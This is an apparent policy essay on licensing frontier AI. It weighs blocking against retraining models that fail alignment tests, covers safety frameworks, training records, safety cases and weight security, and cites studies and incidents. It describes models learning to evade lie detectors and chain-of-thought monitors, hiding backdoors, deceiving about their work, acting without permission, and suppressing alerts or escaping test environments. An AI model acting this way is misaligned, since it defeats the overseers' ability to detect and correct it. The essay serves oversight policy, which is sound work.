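The two are equal when r = p(a − m) / ((1 − m)(pa + (1 − p)m)). With the numbers above this is 0.35 / 0.45, so repair must succeed about 78% of the time to match blocking. That is demanding, since the developer can't directly see which repairs worked. Every retrained model eventually passes the test, including those that only learned to hide the fault.

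The retraining formula assumes, perhaps too generously, that aligned models which fail the test stay aligned after retraining. A test might, for example, penalize a model for admitting mistakes. An honest model with a few small faults would fail it, and retraining could teach that model to stop admitting them. If half of the 70 aligned models that failed became misaligned in retraining, every aligned share in the retraining rows would drop by 3.5 points. The worst row would then be 66.5%, lower than the share with no test.

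### Checking a model and training against the check

Alignment researchers have debated this choice at length. *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different to training against one* (MacDermott, 2025) uses a more pessimistic example than the one above. In MacDermott's example, 90% of a developer's training ideas produce misaligned models, and the developer has a test that 90% of aligned models pass and 90% of misaligned models fail. If the developer discards each model that fails and tries another idea, the first model that passes has a 50% chance of being aligned. If the developer instead penalizes failing the test during training, MacDermott thinks the chance is probably about 10%, the same as with no test.

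Training makes many small changes to a model's parameters, each in a direction that improves its score. MacDermott assumes that for any misaligned model that fails a test, a very similar misaligned model passes it. A small change that hides the fault is then easier for training to reach than a large change that removes it. Discarding a failed model does not push models toward hiding faults, because the developer only picks from the models its methods produce.

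Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, made a related point in 2022 about tools that read a model's thoughts: "Optimizing against an interpreted thought optimizes against interpretability." Byrnes (2026), in *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training*, quotes him and agrees about today's language models. Byrnes makes an exception for systems in which the training signal changes what the system wants but can't directly change the part that the tool reads. He thinks the human brain works somewhat like this. Current language models have no such separation, so the exception doesn't help someone drafting a license now.

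MacDermott's conclusion, that training against a misalignment detector is doomed, is probably too strong as a general rule. *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, a reply to his post, uses the odds formula to show why. Training on a test can lower the ratio of pass rates and still give better final odds if it raises the starting odds enough. If training on the test raised the aligned share of candidates from 70% to 90% but made the test worthless afterwards, the chance of an aligned model would be 90%, compared with 84% from blocking. The reply suggests that this is most plausible early in training, when a model is too weak to fake its answers and its values have not yet settled.

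Neel Nanda, who researches the inner workings of AI models, objects to the taboo on different grounds. All training pushes a model toward some imperfect measure of good behavior, such as a reviewer's opinion of its answers, and he sees no reason in principle why measures that use a model's internals should be off limits. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* (2026), a long review of the debate, presents his view and a reply from Bronson Schoen. Schoen thinks it is most important to have a detector held out of training, because a developer that trains directly on the model's internals and then sees no more bad behavior may only have taught the model to disguise its internals. He also expects companies to use a technique that looks helpful unless someone has already shown that it causes models to hide bad behavior.

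The review favors training on some measures and keeping others back for checking, which seems like the right starting point for a license. It would let a developer learn from a failed test, as long as it then checks the repaired model with a test it hasn't trained on. In the example where half of the repairs work, the aligned share is 79%. A second test with the same pass rates would raise it to about 89% if officials block the models that fail. This assumes the second test is as good at catching models that learned to hide from the first one, which is a lot to assume if the two tests are similar.

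Another option is to run the alignment tests on the version of the model from before the developer trained against the detector, as *Don't you mean the most conditionally forbidden technique?* proposes. The results would still be informative, though they would come from a slightly different model than the one on sale.

The type of fault also matters. A strict ban on retraining would leave known faults in models, which may be unsafe, as *When should we train against a scheming monitor* notes. The 2026 review treats training out reward hacking, in which a model gets credit for a task without doing it, as fairly acceptable, but advises that a company that catches a model scheming should probably not deploy that model. It also lists responses to reward hacking that put less pressure on the model to hide than a penalty does, such as fixing the training task that made cheating possible. A license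 could reflect this difference by requiring a developer to withhold a model caught scheming and to find the cause of reward hacking.

### Repeated attempts

Blocking also has a weakness, because the developer will try again. The 84% figure assumes that each new candidate is independent of the last. The reply to MacDermott argues that this is unrealistic, because successive training runs at one company will look nearly identical to an outsider and the same people come up with all the ideas. A failure is therefore evidence against the next candidate too.

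In the extreme case, a developer's method yields either only aligned models or only misaligned ones. Suppose there is a 70% chance that it yields aligned ones. If the first candidate fails the test and the second passes, the second has about a 47% chance of being aligned. If the first two fail and the third passes, the third has about a 13% chance. If all developers had unlimited attempts, each would eventually get a pass, so 70% of the passing models would be aligned, the same share as without a test.

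Real methods are somewhere in between. But if a license depends only on whether the released model passed, a developer that passes on its tenth attempt is treated the same as one that passes on its first. It would be better to require the developer to report every candidate that failed and explain what it changed before trying again. Using the failures to abandon a bad method is more valuable than filtering, because it makes the next candidate more likely to be aligned. MacDermott's approach also has the drawback that officials would block most candidates when aligned models are rare, 82% of them in his example. By the formula above, repair would have to succeed only about half the time to match that.

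### What the experiments found

The main experiment on training with a lie detector gave mixed results. Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, built about 65,000 examples, each with background facts, a question, and one truthful and one deceptive answer. In one example, an app has recommended unsuitable content to children, and the chief financial officer asks whether anything unusual has happened. One answer admits the incident, and the other denies it.

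The two researchers, both at the safety research group FAR.AI, then trained a small Meta model, Llama-3.1-8B, on ratings from simulated reviewers. These reviewers preferred a lie to the truth about 73% of the time, but only 5% of the time when a lie detector had flagged the lie. The detector was a simple classifier that ran on the model's internal activity.

The trained model lied in 8% of its answers when the detector caught 95% of lies, but in 93% when the detector caught only 57%, nearly always in ways that the detector missed. The lying rate changed abruptly at a detection rate of about 70 to 75%. Those results came from reinforcement learning, in which the model tries out its own answers and learns from their scores. A different method, in which the model learns from fixed pairs of answers, kept lying below 25% at realistic detection rates, probably because the model had little chance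 to discover which lies worked. A strong penalty for drifting away from an honest starting version also reduced lying. Increasing that penalty pushed the lying rate toward zero with a detector that caught about 70% of lies.

These results suggest that the repair rate in the formula depends heavily on how good the test is and how the developer retrains. They are not an estimate of that rate, since the training rewarded undetected lies, which no developer would do on purpose. The experiment also used only one dataset and a small model already trained to be honest. Cundy and Gleave are unsure whether the approach would work at larger scale. Detectors seem to improve as models grow, but bigger models probably need fewer examples to learn to evade them. Cundy and Gleave recommend, among other things, using detectors that catch over 90% of lies and keeping an additional monitor out of training.

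According to the 2026 review, Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 3.7 to hide backdoors in code while avoiding detection. One monitor read only the final code, and the other also read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. Training against either monitor alone taught the model to use its reasoning to evade that monitor. When Anthropic trained against both, the model could not use its reasoning to improve its backdoors without the second monitor detecting it. This result is hopeful because it suggests that two different tests may be much harder to fool than one, at least for a model of that ability.

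### Keeping a test out of training

A rule that developers must hold back some tests from training is useful only if they succeed in doing so, and they have made mistakes. Many researchers treat the chain of thought as a kind of held-out test because it may reveal a model's intent to misbehave. If the training signal depends on the chain of thought, the model may learn to write reasoning that merely looks good.

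In *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research describes how Anthropic exposed the chain of thought to the training signal in about 8% of training episodes for Claude Mythos Preview. The same error affected two earlier models and went unnoticed for a long time. Redwood also points out that Anthropic didn't rely much on the chain of thought in its claims about risk.

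Redwood thinks that checking 100 random samples of the training signal's input would probably have exposed the error. If 8% of samples have the fault, the chance that none of 100 random samples has it is about 1 in 4,000. The inspector would have to know what to look for, and this method wouldn't work for very rare faults. An earlier Anthropic error affected under 0.01% of samples, so checking 100 would have had at most a 1% chance of finding an affected one. Redwood guesses that a process to catch most such errors before training would have taken a couple of person-weeks to set up.

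This process duty takes little effort to meet and has a real connection to alignment. The check keeps a test informative without improving the model itself, so a later decision to block release can filter out misaligned models.

A developer can also make a test unreliable without training on it. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* reports that training on a model's final answers alone can still make its chain of thought look safe. A model that learns to produce safe-looking answers may also start to produce safe-looking reasoning. A sworn statement that the developer never trained on a test is therefore weaker evidence than it seems, and officials would have good reason to ask for new tests.

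### How an expected examination could change training

So far the tests have come after training. A developer that expects an examination might also train its model differently from the start, so the examination could affect the model even if the examiner never blocks anything. The developer might work harder to align the model, or it might just train the model to pass the examination.

Suppose failing the examination costs a developer $1 billion in delay, and the illustrative pass rates are the same as before. More careful training that raises the chance of an aligned model from 70% to 80% raises the overall chance of passing from 75% to 80%, which is worth $50 million to the developer. Training that teaches a misaligned model to pass 90% of the time raises the overall chance from 75% to 90%, which is worth $150 million. In this example, gaming the examination is worth three times as much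 to the developer as the more careful training, and it may well be cheaper.

The prospect of an examination would improve training only if failing hurt the developer, through a refusal or a delay it couldn't make up. The examination would also have to distinguish aligned models from misaligned ones, since the reward for careful training shrinks to nothing as their pass rates converge. In the example, if misaligned models also passed 90% of the time, careful training would give the developer no advantage, however large the penalty for failing.

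The developer must also find it harder to prepare a misaligned model to pass the examination than to train an aligned one. That would require an examiner who uses tests the developer hasn't seen and changes them often. FAR.AI points out in *The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* that relying on alignment tests means trusting that models cannot game them. Finally, the developer must know how to make an aligned model more likely. Developers know a few ways, such as fixing training tasks that reward cheating. Once a developer has used the known methods, a larger penalty would mostly lead it to prepare its models better for the examination.

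A developer also has a reason to run weak tests if it can lose its license because of what its own tests find. A drafter can reduce this incentive by letting the examiner choose the tests, and by punishing concealment more heavily than a bad result that the developer reports and acts on.

This is an argument from incentives, and the evidence for it is thin. In the closest case, OpenAI built an automated scan and discovered that it had accidentally let the training signal for some models depend on their chain of thought. It showed Redwood Research a draft of its account before publishing. According to Redwood's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*, OpenAI staff then added answers to all of the reviewer's most important questions. The outside review improved the disclosure, but it came after training, so the case doesn't show whether OpenAI would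 have trained the models differently if it had expected the review.

### Three questions for each duty

1. What does the duty find? It should produce something that would probably look different for an aligned model and a misaligned one. A count of testing hours would be the same for both.
2. Who must act on the finding? Under S. 2938 nobody would have to. Findings can still help when nobody has to act, because, as Redwood Research's *To be legible, evidence of misalignment probably has to be behavioral* notes, researchers can use a detector to study ways of removing misalignment, and staff can change their plans. That depends on the goodwill of people inside the company, so a license should name the person who has to act and set a deadline.
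3. Can the developer fake the act? It is hard to fake withholding a model from the public, although the company could go on using the model internally. It is much easier to fake a repair, and a developer can do so without meaning to, by retraining until the model stops failing. To find out whether the repair was real, the examiner needs a test that played no part in the retraining.

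## Documentation, safety frameworks and safety cases

Nearly everything an examiner learns about a frontier model starts with something the developer wrote. A license could require four documents. Before training, the developer files a safety framework, its policy on which risks it tests for and what it will do when a model crosses a stated threshold. During training, it keeps a record of how it trains the model. At release, it publishes a model card, also known as a transparency report, which describes the model and its test results, and submits a safety case, a structured argument that the model is acceptably safe for a particular use. A developer could file all four without changing the model it trains, so the license has to require information that a developer with an unsafe model would struggle to supply.

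### The safety framework

According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, Anthropic published the first safety framework in September 2023, and 11 other companies have since adopted similar ones. Most contain if-then commitments. For example, if a model can give serious help to someone building a biological weapon, the company must have certain safeguards in place before releasing it.

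METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do, compared the 12 published frameworks in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). All 12 include safeguards for deployment, but only nine state conditions for halting deployment and eight for halting development. Only three, from Google DeepMind, Naver and xAI, list misalignment or loss of control as a separate risk category. These counts show only what a framework mentions, so a vague promise counts as much as a firm one. For instance, METR credits xAI with thresholds, though xAI wrote in its framework that it "may utilize" them.

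For alignment, it matters a great deal whether a threshold concerns capabilities or propensities. Most frameworks set thresholds for capabilities, or what a model can do, and a company whose model crosses one must add safeguards that limit harm, such as tighter security. The EU's code of practice also allows thresholds for propensities, or what a model tends to do. For example, a developer could commit to stopping training and finding the cause if a model deceives its testers in more than 1 of 1,000 trials. That commitment could have a model effect or a filter effect, because crossing the threshold forces a repair or a halt. The EU code also asks for measurable risk tiers, including at least one that the model has not yet reached. Without that tier, there would be no threshold left to trigger further duties as the model improves.

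To check whether a safety framework commits the developer to anything, an examiner can invent a test result, give it to two outsiders along with the framework, and ask each what the developer must now do. If they disagree, or if both answer that the developer will do whatever it considers appropriate, the framework is empty, because no result could put the developer in breach of it.

### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

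In February 2026, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had violated California's SB 53, which requires large developers to follow their own safety frameworks. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's framework calls for special safeguards on models with high cybersecurity risk, to prevent them from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding their abilities. GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, had reached that risk level, and the group said OpenAI appeared to have released it without those safeguards.

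OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework, but conceded that the wording was "ambiguous". It had explained in the safety report released with the model that the extra safeguards apply only when high cyber risk is combined with long-range autonomy. The company may well have always meant this, but it wrote the ambiguous wording itself and published the interpretation that favored release when it released the model. A license could prevent this by requiring the developer to file any new interpretation before it tests the model.

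The FRONTIER Act would partly do that. According to Rep. Trahan's office, an official in the Commerce Department would have 180 days to set minimum requirements for frameworks and define which changes to them are material. Under SB 53, the developer mostly decides what its framework contains and risks a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, according to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026).

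A license should name the document it enforces, preferably the one with the strongest promises, because a company may have more than one safety framework. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to explain how it meets legal requirements. Its older Preparedness Framework stays in force and includes practices that go beyond the law. Anthropic also has a separate compliance framework. A company with two such documents can probably weaken its voluntary promises without breaching the law, since its legal duty attaches to the more modest document. The legal version can also be narrower in scope. OpenAI applies the risk process in its version to models it has deployed externally, and to internal ones only in some cases.

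California is now testing another route by suing OpenAI under the state's unfair-competition and nuisance laws. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed in November 2026 after the Hugging Face breach, alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies and misled the public about its safeguards. An OpenAI spokesperson told the Associated Press that the state seemed to be singling out the company over a challenge that every major lab has identified (*California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026).

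No court has ruled on the claims, but the complaint shows why officials should get documents in advance. The state says OpenAI answered its subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. A licensing authority could have required the records before the tests began.

### Anthropic's pause pledge

Until February 2026, Anthropic had a self-imposed commitment that resembled a license condition. It described its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) as a public commitment "not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risks acceptable. Version 3.0 dropped that language. Williams and Freund, writing for the research center GovAI, point out that the old pledge was weaker than it looked because a footnote let Anthropic relax its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass the same threshold without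 equivalent ones.

In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) explained that its thresholds had turned out much more ambiguous than it expected. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the results didn't show that the risk was high. A large laboratory trial it supported also gave ambiguous results, and such trials take so long that stronger models are released before they finish. Anthropic also said that the federal government had moved slowly on safety and that the security requirements at the highest levels might be impossible for any company to meet alone.

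Williams and Freund say competition was the main reason. Anthropic argued that if it paused alone, less careful companies would take the lead and it would lose its ability to do safety research. Semafor reports that an executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Williams and Freund also say the old policy gave the company a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so would trigger expensive safeguards or a pause.

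Anthropic kept its existing safeguards but replaced the pledge with a Risk Report, published every three to six months, and a list of public, non-binding safety goals. Williams and Freund were rather negative at first but came to prefer an honest policy to a pledge the company would not have kept. They still worry that Anthropic is "grading its own homework", since outside review of the reports is mandatory only in narrow circumstances. The blogger thezvi reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the company closely think it broke its commitments.

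Two smaller changes matter more for alignment. Once a model could do the work of an entry-level researcher, the old policy would have required an "affirmative case" explaining how Anthropic had reduced the risks. The new one recommends that the whole industry provide a "strong argument", at a higher threshold, but doesn't bind Anthropic to produce one. But it also adds a category for high-stakes sabotage, in which a model with extensive access manipulates how its successors are trained. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on July 8, less than five months after version 3.0, so a license that only requires a developer to follow its own policy would enforce requirements that keep changing.

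A license would solve only part of this. It would weaken the argument from competition, because domestic rivals would face the same conditions, though foreign rivals would not. It would leave thresholds ambiguous and strengthen the incentive not to declare that a model has crossed one, since a developer that did so could lose its permission to release the model. The best answer is probably to treat a model as past the threshold unless the developer shows that it isn't. Anthropic says it took roughly this approach in doubtful cases.

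Some evidence suggests that a safety framework can change what a company builds. Anthropic says its policy pushed it to develop better classifiers, programs that screen users' requests and the model's answers, to block help with chemical and biological weapons. This is the company's own account, and the classifiers limit harm without changing the model's goals.

### The training record

A finished model reveals little about how its developer trained it, so an examiner needs a record made at the time. The record matters most for reinforcement learning, where the scores come from a grader that is often another AI model. A license should require the developer to log:

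- each stage of training and the data it used
- every grader, with the exact information the grader received
- which alignment tests fed into training and which ones the developer held back
- every candidate model that failed an alignment test, and what the developer changed afterwards

Even a company that takes documentation seriously may not yet have a complete record of its critical development activities. In February 2026, Anthropic listed "comprehensive, centralized records" of these activities among its goals.

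A developer can meet a documentation requirement in name only by writing a policy statement after training, such as a page saying it does not train on its alignment tests. An examiner can detect this by picking a day in the middle of the training run and asking for the input a grader received that day. A developer that kept logs during training could retrieve it quickly, while one that did not would have to reconstruct it and would probably leave gaps.

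Such a record can affect the model itself. For example, OpenAI aims to keep a model's chain of thought away from the graders used in reinforcement learning, so the model is not directly rewarded for writing reasoning that only looks good.

OpenAI accidentally broke this rule by letting graders see the reasoning in some of the training of GPT-5.4 Thinking and several smaller or faster models. The company found no clear loss in how well people could monitor the models, though it could not rule out effects that are harder to measure. The reviewer at Redwood Research mostly agreed with its analysis, and OpenAI kept the policy.

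An examiner can check compliance because the rule concerns what text the grader received. Random sampling would find a common fault, but an examiner would need to sample about 30,000 training episodes for a 95% chance of finding a fault that affects 0.01% of them. That is too many to read, but software can easily search them for reasoning text in the grader's input. The condition should therefore require an automated check of every episode during training, when the developer can still stop and fix any fault.

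The rule keeps evidence of the model's bad aims visible, so researchers can trace a fault to its cause, but it does not improve those aims.

### The model card

In April 2025 OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a model card, saying it was not a frontier model. Google published the card for Gemini 2.5 Pro about three weeks after it first made the model available to the public. Both releases predated SB 53, which now requires a transparency report at release. Under a licensing system, the authority could withhold permission until the developer submitted the card.

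Model cards that are published on time but contain little information are a harder problem than late ones. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, run by researchers at Stanford and other universities, scores companies on 100 indicators of what they disclose. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, though the researchers also changed some indicators and added companies. In 2025, IBM scored 95 and xAI scored 14. The index measures openness, so a company could score well by thoroughly describing a misaligned model.

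The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, has expert reviewers grade companies' safety practices, and no company earned better than a C+ in 2025. Forkast reports that the institute has also warned that developers are quietly retreating from their safety commitments.

An empty card has pages of pass rates and a sentence about extensive testing. A useful one would let an examiner work out how much a pass is worth:

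- which version of the model the developer tested, and how it differs from the released version
- each alignment test's pass rate, with an estimate of the share of misaligned models it would catch
- how many earlier candidates failed, and what changed between attempts
- how often the model showed signs of recognizing a test
- when employees began using the model, and what went wrong

An examiner can rerun one of the reported tests and compare the model card with the training record. The comparison matters because a high pass rate means little if the model was trained on the test.

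Redactions can undermine these requirements. The FRONTIER Act would let developers withhold material to protect trade secrets, risk-prevention mechanisms, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026), which critiques a similar proposal from OpenAI, calls such categories "broad enough to absorb almost anything". Under OpenAI's proposal, the developer would write the framework and the report and choose what to leave out, and the yearly audit would not check the omissions. Khan recommends a fixed list of fields, a schedule, a place to file, someone to settle disputes over redactions, and a complete confidential copy for the regulator. The confidential copy is probably the most important, since it would let the regulator see what the public version omits.

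### How a safety case works

Unlike the other documents, a safety case has to argue for a conclusion. Safety-critical industries such as nuclear power have long used safety cases. In 2024, researchers at Anthropic adopted the UK AI Safety Institute's definition, under which the argument must show that a system is safe "for a given application in a given environment". A safety case for a chatbot therefore does not cover the same model with access to a company's servers.

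Each case has three parts:

1. The claim states what is safe, where and for how long.
2. The argument breaks the claim into smaller claims that together would make it true.
3. The evidence supports each of the smaller claims, through tests, logs or analysis.

The Anthropic researchers thought a full safety case could easily run to hundreds of pages and would ideally put an upper bound on the probability of catastrophe. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) recommends that developers be able to explain why a system is safe enough to develop as well as to deploy. This matters for licensing because a case written only at release comes too late to prevent harm during testing.

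The standard warning about empty safety cases is the loss of a British Nimrod patrol aircraft, which caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official review, found that the aircraft's recently completed safety case had missed the dangers behind the fire, and that the people preparing it had assumed the aircraft was "safe anyway". A frontier developer that has already announced a launch date faces the same temptation to treat its safety case as paperwork.

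An examiner can look for signs that a safety case is genuine. A genuine case names the evidence that would prove it wrong, and the developer can point to something it changed because a step in the argument failed. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes safety cases as "defensible" arguments, which implies that someone challenges them. A license could require the developer to pay for a second team to write the strongest case against release.

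### A case that a model will not undermine its developers

Suppose a developer wants to let a new model write and run code for its own engineers. The claim could be: "For the next three months, on these systems, this model will not sabotage our research, disable our monitoring or copy itself to outside computers." There are three main ways to argue for it.

| Step in the argument | Evidence the developer can offer | Where the evidence runs out |
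| --- | --- | --- |
| The model is unable to do it | Tests in which the model tries to sabotage code or escape | The model may underperform on purpose, and the argument fails once models become capable enough |
| The model would fail if it tried | Trials in which a model under orders to cause harm faces the real monitoring | The model's own attacks may be better than the ones the testers ordered |
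| The model will not try | Alignment tests, its written reasoning, the training record | A misaligned model that recognizes the tests may look the same |

The second argument is the easiest to quantify. Suppose monitors catch 99% of sabotage attempts and staff shut the model down at the first alert. Even if the model is certainly misaligned, the chance that it ever succeeds is about 1%. But if staff overlook the alerts and the model makes 100 attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 63%. The safety case therefore depends on how people react as much as on the monitors. California's complaint alleges that, in the weeks before the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI "ignored or missed signs" that its agents had escaped their testing environment. If that is true, a safety case based on an excellent catch rate would still have been wrong.

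The 99% catch rate also has to hold while the model is in use. The complaint cites OpenAI's October 2026 report that agents inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. A catch rate measured beforehand would not count such attempts.

Long tasks cause a similar problem for the other two arguments. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes employees' limited use of a model built to work for long periods. The model failed in ways that pre-deployment tests had not captured. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the failures and improved the model's alignment on long tasks before restoring limited access. The evidence in a safety case for that model would have become outdated within the first weeks of use, so a case should have an expiry date and a list of events that cancel it.

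A license could require the safety case to hold even if the model is misaligned, which limits the argument to things that examiners can test today. But meeting this requirement shows that the developer can contain the model, and does little to make alignment more likely. Alternatively, the license could accept the third argument, which addresses alignment directly but relies on the weakest evidence.

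Deciding what a safety case should rest on gets harder as models gain access to more systems. OpenAI writes in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it relies heavily on isolation and monitoring during training, and that alignment becomes more important as deployment widens. A safety case would then depend more on the alignment argument when a failure would do the most damage.

### Safety cases before training continues

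On September 28, 2026, OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, a set of guidelines that would move this work into training. The guidelines state that "structured safety documentation should be required" before a developer continues any frontier reinforcement-learning run. They cover technical safeguards, operating practices and investigations of misalignment incidents. OpenAI describes full safety cases as an "aspirational north star", so the documentation it would require now is less than a full safety case. It also acknowledges that such cases will be hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of AI capability brings unplanned complexity.

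The timing is the most valuable part of the proposal. At release, a developer has already paid for the model and has customers waiting, so a bad finding leads to a delay or a patch. In the middle of a training run, the developer can still change the tasks or graders that are teaching the model to cheat, and the rest of training builds on the correction. A safety case at that point could change the model itself, if the developer must look for such problems and may not continue training until it has dealt with them.

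By November OpenAI reported that it had introduced safety cases, required stronger evidence of aligned behavior throughout training, and made a model's advance to each new stage depend on a safety review. The rules and the reviewers are the company's own. Decisions "may be reviewed" with its Safety Advisory Group, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them. A license condition could use the same stages, but it would have to replace "may" with "must", require the company to send the safety case to the authority, and state which findings stop the run.

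In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger thezvi doubted that the guidelines would be enough but thought full implementation would be "miles ahead of where we are today". That seems right, though a developer that judges its own safety case has the same conflict of interest that undermined the Nimrod safety case.

### Which documents could make a difference

In the best recent example of a filter effect, which thezvi wrote about, OpenAI canceled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because it did worse than its predecessor on alignment tests. It was more deceptive about what it had done, and it went ahead with tasks without asking permission. OpenAI's framework may have contributed to the decision, but Altman described canceling as normal business, since users would not have liked the model. A license matters most when a misaligned model would sell well. OpenAI hopes to train more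 models from the same base, so the authority would want to know whether further training had removed the fault or taught the model to hide it.

| Document | Effect it could have | Condition |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Safety framework | Filter effect, sometimes a model effect | It has thresholds for what a model tends to do, and crossing one blocks release or forces a repair |
| Training record | Model effect, partly by keeping later tests informative | It carries rules about training, such as the one on graders, and someone checks the logs during the run |
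| Model card | Filter effect | Officials can refuse release because of its contents, and it estimates how many misaligned models the tests catch |
| Safety case | Model effect during training, filter effect at release | Officials can reject it, and the alignment argument uses evidence that a misaligned model would be unlikely to produce |

Without those conditions, the framework and the safety case can still limit harm if they commit the developer to real safeguards, while the training record and the model card serve only as records. A drafter who could get only one of the four past a legislature should probably choose the training record. It is the least visible to the public, but an examiner can check it against logs, and the grader rule shows that it can affect the model before anyone has solved the problem of measuring alignment.

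## Security of weights, training and test environments

A training record is only as reliable as the systems that hold it. If an intruder can rewrite the logs, or an employee can add data without anyone noticing, the examiner is checking a story that someone else may have edited. A security condition would require the developer to control who can copy, change or reach the model and the things used to make it. It would cover four areas:

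- Theft of the weights. Anyone who copies them has the whole model and can run it without safeguards.
- Insiders. Employees, contractors and the company's own AI agents already have access that an outsider would have to steal.
- Training data and code. Someone who alters them can alter what the model learns.
- Training and test environments. Developers try to run unfinished models in closed-off computer systems, so that whatever a model does there affects nobody outside.

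### RAND's five security levels

Most discussion of weight security uses the five levels in *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 study by the policy research organization RAND. The study defines each level by the attackers a system should withstand. It draws on interviews with about 30 experts from AI companies, the security industry and government, and lists 38 ways to steal a model, from guessed passwords to bribery and armed break-ins.

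| Level | Attackers the system should withstand | Examples of what RAND expects |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SL1 | Amateurs and untargeted mass attacks | Multifactor login, regular software updates |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights kept on servers and never on laptops, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal hacking groups, and insiders such as disgruntled employees | Access to weights only through software that makes copying hard, two independent layers of defense |
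| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hacking groups | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave, four independent layers |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Weights on a fully isolated network except in production use, eight independent layers |

Hardware that limits transfer speed works because weights are large. One terabyte takes about 12 days to copy out at one megabyte a second, which gives staff time to notice. Some of the experts thought such limits would burden legitimate users little, while others thought they would do harm and not stop theft. The experts largely agreed on SL1 and SL2 but disagreed more at each higher level. A few doubted that any system could seriously hinder the most capable states.

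SL3 is probably the lowest level that makes sense for a license. SL2 doesn't count insiders among the attackers, although RAND calls them one of the biggest risks for a company at that level. RAND judged in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5, and that doing so would likely take help from national security agencies. Unless that has changed, a license requiring SL5 would amount to a ban. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* is a first draft of a standard for that level, and IFP, a Washington think tank, has proposed a national sprint to reach it.

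A license needs more than these levels, because RAND didn't intend them as a complete standard. The study excluded tampering with training data or the model itself, as well as theft of know-how. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) adds five matching levels for theft of know-how, which is harder to guard than weights because an employee can pass some of it on in a short conversation.

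Nobody outside the companies can tell which security level each one meets, because this is not publicly stated anywhere, according to *Security*, a talk on data centers and model weights published by FAR.AI. Some companies do describe their measures. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company concluded in April that its exposure was growing faster than its defenses. It moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, cut the number of human and automated accounts with standing access to systems holding weights, and set its computing clusters to block all outgoing traffic by default. These steps are sensible, but an official can't tell from them which attackers the company could now stop. A licensing authority could ask the company for that assessment in confidence, since publishing it would help attackers.

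### What guarding the weights does for alignment

Guarding the weights limits harm by keeping thieves from running the model unmonitored and by making it harder for a misaligned model to copy itself to outside computers. It does not change the probability that the model is aligned, because it does not affect what the model tries to do.

Securing the weights also protects the power to withhold a model, which every filter effect depends on. In the earlier example, officials blocked 250 of 1,000 models, which raised the aligned share of released models from 70% to 84%. Of the 250 blocked models, 180 were misaligned. If thieves stole and used a representative tenth of the blocked models, the aligned share of all models in use would fall to about 82%. If they stole and used all 250, the share would return to 70%, the same as without the tests.

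Blocked models need the most protection because they are more likely to be misaligned than models on sale. A company may be tempted to protect a canceled model less once it stops earning money. The license should require the developer to secure the weights for as long as it keeps a copy. This requirement has no purpose for a model that the developer has released openly.

### Who should write the standard

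Under S. 5616, a U.S. Senate bill of 2024, the director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency would develop or choose a security standard together with the National Security Agency (NSA), NIST and the bill's new Under Secretary. Developers would have to implement the standard and report on their progress, and those that did not comply would face a fine of up to $1 million a day.

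The bill leaves several gaps. The new office may verify the reports but isn't required to. The bill sets a one-year deadline for the red-teaming standards but no deadline for the security standards. It also covers only models accessible to US users, so on a plain reading, a new company with one unreleased model would have no security duty until release, and someone could steal the weights before then. Requiring a license before training would avoid this last problem.

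The FRONTIER Act leaves more to the company. Under the July text, a large developer describes in its own safety framework how it protects unreleased weights from unauthorized modification or transfer. The federal minimum requirements for frameworks would also have to address security, but how strict they are would depend on regulations that nobody has written yet.

The best argument for the agencies is that they know more about the attackers. National security experts told RAND that the vast majority of attacks by the best-resourced states never become public, and even some senior security specialists don't know of certain tools or think them infeasible. A company deciding for itself will also tend to spend too little on security, because much of the damage from the theft of a dangerous model falls on people outside the company.

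One argument against detailed official security requirements is that developers know their own systems and AI-specific defenses change quickly. Such requirements can also distract a security team from its actual weaknesses. RAND notes that general frameworks such as NIST's have moved toward letting each organization define its own requirements. But it warns that a company can follow a flexible framework faithfully and remain insecure. A company can also rewrite its own framework when a requirement becomes expensive.

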